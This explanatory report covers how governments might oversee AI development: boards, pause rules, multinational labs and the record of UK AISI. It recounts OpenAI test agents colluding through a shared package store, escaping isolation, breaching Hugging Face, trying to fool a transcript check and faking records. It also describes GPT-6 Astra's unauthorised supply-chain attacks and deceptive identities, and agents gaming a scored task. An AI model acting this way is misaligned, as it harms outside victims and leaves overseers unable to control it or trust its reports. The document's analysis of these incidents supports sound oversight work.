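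Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the board's members as the US does for its Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the country's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. Unlike the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations, hers could forbid a training run. It would need more than a simple majority to approve a risky step, such as using a new model inside the project.

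The party limit would make it harder for a president to fill the board with allies, but he might still dismiss members who opposed him. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a reason, and in recent years the Supreme Court has given presidents more freedom to remove such officials. Congress could make the board's approval a legal condition for spending money on a training run, so that a president who emptied the board would have nobody to approve the next run.

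The pause rules would give junior staff unusual power. An employee who feared an immediate danger would tell one designated person, who would stop the run. That person would not use the model while on duty, so it couldn't talk them out of stopping the run. More senior people would have to approve longer pauses, and the board would make the final decision. Toyota similarly lets any production-line worker stop the line. A spy could misuse the rule to slow the project, but only for about an hour before someone senior had to approve a longer pause.

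The plan for automated research may do the most to prevent a coup, because it would keep people in the lab. If AI made research 30 times faster, reviewers might have to work at least 30 times as many hours to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a firm limit on the speed-up.

### Dissent channels and whistleblowers

A dissent channel lets employees object to a decision without going to the press. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one for disagreements about safety. A panel of three reviews each objection, and the employee can appeal. Ideally, the panelists have relevant expertise and come from outside the employee's chain of command. Some other agencies only require leaders to read the complaint. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a process that ends in a decision.

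She would also let a surrogate argue the case, so that the employee could stay anonymous. This would work better in a large team than in a secret compartment of five people, where everyone could guess who had complained.

Whistleblower law has gaps. It protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but a danger from AI may be hard to prove before it causes harm. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. Another gap is that training a model to favour the director may not be illegal. Forethought therefore wants explicit rules against secret loyalties, which would also make it clearer what an employee should report.

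Auditors would need enough access to confirm such a report. Forethought recommends letting them see the training data, the training code and its change history, because a hidden loyalty might be easier to find there than in the model's answers. The lab could also store a hash of the finished weights in several places, so that any later change could be detected. This wouldn't detect tampering during training, so the lab would also need separate teams for different stages of the work and more than one person to review each change.

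Even if a government lab is well run, the army it supplies may not be, so the armed forces need their own limits. Forethought suggests that different officers should control separate groups of autonomous weapons, or that several people should have to approve an order to a large group. People should be able to switch the weapons off remotely through a mechanism that doesn't depend on the AI. The army should also buy from several suppliers whose systems come from different AI developers, which would be impossible if the country had only one frontier developer.

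### Several projects, or one model with many sellers

The simplest way to limit an AI project's power is to keep rival projects running. They can test each other's models and hire each other's unhappy employees, and no single director can cut off the public's access to AI. Their leaders could still collude, or a president could pressure them all at once. But a plot is harder to keep secret when it needs the heads of four companies rather than a single director.

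If a government centralised the training, letting private firms adapt the model and sell access would keep prices down and give opposition parties and newspapers a good model. But this would not reveal what the project kept for itself. The project's director could give the firms an older model, or cut off a firm that sold access to the director's critics.

Forethought suggests a stricter rule for any project that gets too far ahead. The project would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. (Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as computing power.) If effective compute grew tenfold each year, the other developers would be about a year behind. This would limit the project's lead and help outside experts keep up their skills, but each buyer would give spies another place to steal the weights.

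Forethought argues that the worst arrangement is for one person or group to have sole access to a dangerous ability, because that makes a coup most likely. But publishing everything would help terrorists, so Forethought recommends sharing the most dangerous abilities with a limited number of people who don't answer to the same boss, such as auditors and legislators from all the main parties.

### Could several countries run a lab together?

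A multinational lab could prevent any one government from controlling the model. Forethought argues that if one member became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought favours a coalition of democracies over a project open to every country, partly because it doubts the US would give up enough power to join a global one. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multinational project.

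There are three main designs. One would copy CERN. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* bases a second on Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The third is a public-private partnership between allied countries, which Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares to the F-35 fighter programme.

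| | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any states that agree to join, possibly including rivals | Nine founders: the US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea; others could join later | The US, its democratic allies in Europe, East Asia and elsewhere, and leading companies |
| Votes | One per state, as at CERN | 52% for the US, with a higher threshold for major decisions | The US decides after consulting the others |
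| Who holds the weights | Everyone, if it published its results as CERN does | Each founder holds part of an encrypted copy | The US, which would host and guard the computers |
| Main objection | Rivals and criminals could use the model | The US would have most of the votes and half the computers | Allies could complain or leave, but not decide |

#### A CERN for AI

European countries built CERN together because particle accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone. Frontier AI has the same problem, but Belfield thinks the comparison fails because CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. A frontier model has obvious military uses, and publishing its weights would make it available to every government and criminal group. He concludes that a joint US-China project is neither feasible nor desirable.

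A CERN for AI that only studied safety would avoid most of this risk, because it would have no frontier model to protect and could publish its methods. People also use "CERN for AI" to mean shared computing. The European Commission has compared its planned AI gigafactories to a CERN for AI, but a company that rented time on them would still own the model it trained.

#### The Intelsat design

In the Intelsat design, members would invest in the project and share its profits. They would forbid training runs above 10^27 operations outside the project unless the project gave permission. The project would hire one or more companies to build the model. Countries that stayed out but kept to the limits would receive part of the profits and could buy access.

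The ban would turn the project into a near-monopoly, so its safety would depend heavily on the voting rules. With 52% of the votes, the US would win every decision that needed a simple majority. According to the proposal's summary, major decisions, such as when to release a model and what limits to place on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four could block a major decision.

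The founders' rule matters more than the US's 52% stake, but the draft treaty in the same document leaves it out. The draft also gives companies shares without votes. If companies bought all of the 23% offered to later investors, and the 10% reserved for countries in good standing also carried no votes, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 67 points, or about 78% of the votes. That would be enough to make every major decision alone and even to amend the treaty.

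Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, possibly through a method called secret sharing. To require two members to unlock the weights, a computer could draw a line whose height at zero is the secret key and give each member a different point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so one member learns nothing about the key, but any two members can find the line and therefore the key. To require six members, the computer would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

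This protects a stored copy, but a computer running the model needs the actual weights, and half of the project's computers would be in the United States. Forethought would therefore give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in all the data centres. It admits that the US might not accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. That would be easier to negotiate but would leave the American half running.

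The arrangement would be temporary, and members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The real Intelsat also began with temporary terms, which initially gave the US about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited every member to 40%. But superintelligence might give the US the power to ignore the other members, which satellites did not.

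Forethought recommends that the temporary terms of a multinational project give each country a fixed number of votes, with more for larger countries. Equal votes for every country would give about 100 small states at least 100 times as many votes per person as the US. If votes changed with population and digital minds ever counted as citizens, a country could gain a majority by copying them.

The Intelsat proposal argues only tentatively that its plan is feasible and desirable, and its author has become more hesitant since first writing it. One reason is that commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. Another is that AI progress may speed up less dramatically than the plan assumes, which would also reduce the danger of one project dominating the world.

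#### The allied partnership

Belfield makes the fewest demands on the US. Allies would contribute money, energy, researchers and chip-making equipment, and companies would build the model and share the profits. He considers several voting systems but expects the US to reject all of them, because each could cause deadlock or leave it outvoted.

Belfield thinks allies would limit abuse of a joint project. Governments paying for it would ask questions, and their parliaments would debate the cost. A president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack or a secret training run with partners watching. Belfield ranks an allied project above private and national ones for resisting misuse, but below them for feasibility. He ranks a national project as the most secure, because each partner in an allied project adds people who could leak or spy.

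Allies would have less leverage once the model exists. They could threaten to withdraw, but the weights would be on American computers under American guard. Britain had a similar problem with the atomic bomb. It sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, and in 1943 the two governments secretly agreed not to use the bomb without each other's consent. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that stopped the US from sharing nuclear secrets. Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

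An ally joining a US-led AI project would have the most bargaining power before it handed over its money and chip-making equipment. It could ask to host some of the computers, along with a copy of the model that it could keep running if the US later withdrew access. The US would have good security reasons to refuse, and many allies would probably join anyway because the alternative might be having no say.

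## Why a government might run a safety research lab instead

A safety lab would have no frontier model of its own for a president to misuse, so it would avoid most of the dangers of a centralised project. It would also be much cheaper. But companies, universities and non-profits already study AI safety, so supporters of a public lab need to show what it would add.

### Why companies do too little safety research

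Suppose a method for catching deceptive models costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of five companies. The total value is 20, so the method is worth developing. But a company that paid for it alone would lose 6, while its four rivals could read the published paper and gain 4 each. Economists call such knowledge a public good, because one company can use it without leaving less for the others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it.

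The companies could share the cost, but each would have a reason to let the others pay. If three of the five split the cost of 10, each would gain about 0.7, and the two that stayed out would gain 4 each. If only two were willing to pay, they would have to spend 10 on something worth a total of 8 to them, so they would probably give up.

Sharing works even less well when most of the benefit goes to people outside the industry. The numbers in this table are invented.

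| Method | Cost | Value to each of five companies | Value to the public | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches deceptive models | 10 | 4 | Not counted | Companies, if at least three share the cost |
| Shows whether a model could help start an epidemic | 25 | 4 | 30 | Only a government or a charity, since all five companies together gain 20 |
| Makes a chatbot follow instructions better | 10 | 12 | 5 | Any one of the companies |

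A public lab that worked on the chatbot would mostly replace private money.

Tests for AI agents may be underfunded. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the AP that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, for example, and could miss a huge mistake it made along the way. A company that developed a better test would have to pay for the work and might have to publish its own model's failures.

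Leading companies do publish safety research, partly because it helps them hire people and reassure customers, so the problem is that they do too little of it. The argument also supports public money more clearly than a public lab, since a government could give grants to universities instead. Governments, like companies, also have a reason to leave the research to others, because Canada, for example, can read what Britain pays for.

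### What a lab inside government can do

The case for a lab, as opposed to grants, depends mostly on secrets and on being available at short notice.

AI companies often can't tell how dangerous a model's answer is, because the relevant facts are classified. In 2025 the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, helped Anthropic build a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was right about 96% of the time in early tests. Weapons experts did this without an AI safety lab, but they would have to repeat the work with every company, and again for biological weapons and cyberattacks. A safety lab with staff who have security clearances could do the work once for all the companies.

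Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said in November 2026 that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Ministers also need advice quickly. When the US government shut down two Claude models in June, someone had to judge within days whether the reported jailbreak was serious. A professor with a research grant has no duty to advise the government at short notice and probably lacks the security clearance to be consulted.

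A government safety research lab has no product to sell, so it can report that a popular safety method doesn't work, or that two rival models have the same flaw, without losing a customer. It also doesn't add another developer to the AI race, but it won't slow the existing ones unless somebody has to act on its findings.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability by having an agent break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an internal research model, trained to be very persistent and never intended for release, did most of the damage.

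Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that couldn't solve them looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could all reach the same store of software packages, and they used it to leave each other messages.

OpenAI published a technical report in August that shows how early the signs appeared.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
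|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for each other in the software store during training | Nothing that the report mentions |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software store, having taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
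| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | No alert reached the people who could have stopped them |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI received an alert, and connected its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

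The victim therefore found the attack first, without knowing whose it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly released Chinese model, which it ran on its own computers.

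OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials.

### What METR and Redwood added

OpenAI invited two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they read messages from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that there were about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

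The investigators' most useful finding was that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had no need to steal the answers, because they had already worked out how to produce any flag, which took them under four hours according to the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026). But they believed that a second check would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got a flag the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked on fooling that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built it.

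The agents also practised falsifying their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one faked action, and all of these fakes were small trials. This matters for every future investigation because transcripts are usually the main evidence.

OpenAI set some of the limits on the work. The seven questions it agreed to didn't cover whether its safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, although the investigators said the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the analysis, although it had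 taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

The outside reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders next time. They admit that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI gave them more access than it had to, inviting them back twice and providing a much larger set of transcripts when they pointed out gaps. The resulting report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

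METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models and examine the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

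### What a public lab could have changed

A public lab that tested models before release would have missed this model, because OpenAI never planned to release it and the harm happened during the testing.

Advice on how to run such tests might have helped a little. A public lab could have recommended checking that every task is possible, and stopping a run if supposedly isolated agents start talking to each other. But OpenAI's responders already knew about an improvised message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. They had no rule requiring them to stop, and a public lab's advice would not have been binding.

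A duty to report serious incidents would probably have mattered more. If OpenAI had been required to tell a public lab what it found on 5 July, an independent expert could have asked why OpenAI was resuming testing two days later. The lab would also have heard from Hugging Face, and could have compared the two cases by 16 July. That would have been too late for Hugging Face, but perhaps early enough to stop the agents from taking over some of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The lab might also have misjudged the danger, as OpenAI did.

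A lab could also have helped Hugging Face directly by keeping a capable model, without the usual safeguards, ready for investigators to use. This wouldn't require a new law.

After the attack, a lab without legal powers would have been in much the same position as METR. Even members of Congress had trouble getting evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered questions from two House Democrats without giving them the logs. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* quotes his complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to order companies to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, but the main model in this attack was never on the market.

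Public ownership wouldn't have made the test safer. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during one of its own hacking tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. UK AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters, for the same reason OpenAI had. Any lab, public or private, that tests hacking realistically will run this risk.

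### Objections that apply to any public lab

Research meant to make models safer can also make them more capable. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and a better product. Tests can have the same effect, because a developer can use a published set of hacking problems to train a model to hack better.

If safety research also speeds up AI progress, this could cancel out much of its benefit. Suppose each new generation of models has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and that companies release four generations over some period. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. A safety method that cuts the risk to 8% per generation would lower this to about 28%. But if the same method speeds up progress so that companies release five generations in that period, the chance is 1 − 0.92^5, which is again about 34%.

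This example is somewhat unfair to safety research, because the fifth generation would have come later anyway and would then have carried the higher risk. But it shows why speed matters. No public lab, company or university can avoid the problem entirely, but a public lab can reduce it by choosing work with little commercial value, such as ways to detect deception. Companies are also least likely to pay for such work.

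A second objection is that the companies with the best models may soon automate safety research and leave a public lab behind. In 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 researched how a weak supervisor can train a model more capable than itself, which people may have to do if AI surpasses them. The supervisor in the experiment was a small language model, which taught a larger one. A score of 0% meant that the larger model did no better than its teacher, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

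Two human researchers had reached 23% after seven days of trying known methods. The copies of Claude shared their findings on a forum and sent their attempts to a server for scoring. They reached 97% after five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour.

The result is impressive but narrow. The best method scored 94% on new mathematics problems but only 47% on programming. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model. Some copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it instructed the larger model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher.

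The experiment also used a problem that a computer could score. Many safety questions, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions, can't be scored this way. METR and Redwood had this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Their AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but one overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two datasets.

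If AI models can produce safety ideas for $22 an hour, a public lab shouldn't try to produce more ideas than they do. It could rent the same models once they are on sale, but the companies would already be using better ones internally. The lab would be more useful checking the results, for instance with tests that the companies and their models haven't seen. Someone other than the developer should do the checking, especially if the developer's own model did the research.

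### Objections that depend on the lab's design

#### Access

A lab without its own frontier models needs companies to let it test theirs. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that UK AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. In January 2026 Narayan would not say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each given UK AISI their latest models before release. A company unhappy with a test could therefore give the lab less time with its next model, and the public might not find out.

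Funding can create the same dependence. In October the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccine development. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in computing power and credits for using their models, so the two companies could provide up to two-thirds of the support. This is less worrying for a biosecurity lab than it would be for one that tests those companies' products.

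A law can largely solve the problem of access to finished models. Gottheimer and a Republican colleague introduced a bill in November that would make developers give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so even this law would work only if the government had enough skilled testers. The sponsors would have to introduce the bill again in January.

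Even with compulsory access, the lab would still depend somewhat on the company. It would have to know that an internal model exists before it could ask for it, and it would need the company's engineers to explain how the model works. For research that doesn't need the best model, the lab could use openly released ones without asking anyone.

#### Good results as cover

A company could use a good test result as cover for a risky release, because it could announce a pass in the same words whether the test was strong or weak. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 70% of those and never fails a safe model. A model that passes then has about a 3% chance of being dangerous, so the pass is real evidence of safety. But if most dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, and it catches only 10% of them, a model that passes still has about a 9% chance of being dangerous.

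The lab can reduce this danger by publishing how long it tested the model, what access it had and what it couldn't check. The danger is much worse if the lab only reports privately to the company, or lets the company choose which findings to mention. Ministers might prefer that arrangement if they were also asking the company to build a data centre in their country.

#### Political control

Ministers can also change what a lab does. In April 2026 the Trump administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The administration has since renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has stopped publishing its research. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According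 to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), an official had already told The Information of plans to move three of the agency's senior staff to the White House.

Some people think this closeness could bring the centre more of the attention and money it needs. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Outsiders can't tell which is happening while the centre publishes nothing.

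A statute would protect a lab better than a minister's promise, but it wouldn't rule out conflicts of interest. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has its own statute, but its chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a senior role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who leads the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the government (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A legislature can also cut any lab's budget, so every design carries some political risk.

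#### Duplicating non-profits and auditors

Non-profit evaluators and private auditors might make a public lab unnecessary. METR and Redwood produced a detailed investigation within a month, probably less time than a new government body would have needed to hire its staff. The companies that signed the White House accord in September also promised to use outside auditors.

State legislators have tried to make such audits more dependable. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report misconduct by auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest frontier developers to have independent audits. The two approaches complement each other, because requiring audits achieves little if anyone can claim to be an auditor.

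An auditor that depends on its client for income still has a reason to be lenient. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, while private firms kept doing the audits.

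AI auditors also have no agreed standard for a good audit. Accountants can check a balance sheet against established rules, but researchers are still inventing the tests that AI auditors need, and some of those tests require classified information. A public lab could develop the tests, repeat a sample of the audits and investigate the worst incidents. If it only ran the same tests as METR or a licensed auditor, with the same access, the government would do better to fund those organizations instead.

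## What existing government safety labs have done

UK AISI has probably tested more unreleased models than any other government lab, and it publishes much of what it finds. Its record is therefore the best evidence of what a public safety lab can do. CAISI, its American counterpart, has about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and most other national institutes have published little.

### How Britain built UK AISI

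In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on large AI models, later named the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, when it hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, recalled in a post for AISI that the science ministry had just one AI researcher when he became the taskforce's chair in June 2023. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 by mid-2026.

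Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on crime and national security and leave bias and free speech to others. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, he told Parliament that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from criminals. The lab has kept publishing research on both, though the new name might have meant less work on models that escape human control.

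UK AISI reports that it gets £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. The £66 million is less than 1% of the low estimate of what it would cost to match Anthropic for a year. AISI pays less than companies do, but its technology chief, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Its legal position is much weaker. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the lab highly effective but points out that it can't compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. The government has promised to give the lab a basis in law, according to the campaign group ControlAI. In November 2026, the lab still had no power to demand a model.

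A good relationship with a company evidently doesn't guarantee a government lab access to its next model. Anthropic had cooperated with UK AISI for years, but AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that the company had withheld its latest model from the lab. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about it in the Commons.

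### Can a model break into a network by itself?

UK AISI tests how well AI models can hack partly with short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, and GPT-5.4 52.4%.

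A real intrusion takes many such tasks in a row, so the lab also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each step and couldn't retry, it would finish all 32 about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. Models can retry, so their real chances are higher, but a model that looks slightly better on short tasks can still be much better at a whole attack.

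In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that by May, Mythos had finished 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure a change like this. Even if Mythos had the same 45% chance of success on every attempt, a gap of three or more between two sets of ten would occur about a quarter of the time. The more important result is that models finished the range at all.

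The network in The Last Ones was weakly defended, so UK AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. It published the results on 1 December.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | Small and weakly defended | Small, with strong security controls |
| Did the builders plant a way in? | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 in April, 6 of 10 in May | No published result |
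| GPT-5.6 Sol | No published result | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | No published result | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No published result | 12 of 12 runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are much stronger evidence than 6 in 10. If its real success rate on this range were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had to work out new techniques and build or repair their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

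The result is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. UK AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The range had no cloud services, which most organisations use, and lacked one of the standard Windows protections. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended. The models still had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after getting past the outer defences. UK AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

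The lab had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the lab's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The mistake left the lab with a test that can't show whether the next model is better, because the two newest models always pass it. It is also a reason for caution about forecasts, since the people who made this one had tested frontier models for three years.

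DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised the first Frontier AI Trends Report from the AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025. The report found that the length of some hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026 AISI said the doubling had sped up and the newest models were ahead of even the earlier trends. It also found that the best openly released models were only four to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that controls access to the best closed models therefore gains a few months before anyone can download something similar.

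### Attacks that nobody asked for

A model that can hack is more dangerous if it also ignores the limits of its task. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, UK AISI gave it a security exercise in a simulation with a fake internet. The researchers counted how often it went outside the scope of the exercise by carrying out a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people will install.

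GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, but GPT-6 Astra's rate was 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive the simulated developers. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, this behavior became less common, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

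Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. A human supervisor could have said no, but the automated reply was fairly realistic because people often use agents for long tasks to avoid answering questions.

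UK AISI considers the test's main weakness to be that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model might attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, or behave better than usual if it suspects a safety test. Based on its reading of the transcripts and on earlier incidents with real victims, the lab concluded that Astra might act the same way outside a simulation as it did in the test.

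OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions. This seems to contradict UK AISI's result, but both can be true because OpenAI tested web browsing and office work, whereas UK AISI used a hacking exercise with the model's cyber filters off. OpenAI's test is more relevant to a company that wants to use Astra for office work, and UK AISI's to one that wants it to look for security flaws. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

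### Persuasion and safeguards

UK AISI has also studied whether models can change people's minds. In December 2025, it and outside academics published three experiments in Science in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more so. The most effective approach was to give people a lot of factual claims, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The participants had agreed to take part, and people who encounter a persuasive chatbot elsewhere can end the conversation.

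Other tests measure how easily a user can get round a model's safeguards. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful responses. Only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but every model failed at least once, and an attacker needs only one method that works. Safeguards have since improved. The Trends Report found that the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works against most of a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The experts still succeeded against every system.

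### The lab's own accident

In July 2026, UK AISI put outsiders at risk during one of its tests. It was comparing an old cyber range with a new one by running seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates are hard to generalise because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and working accounts for others, which later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

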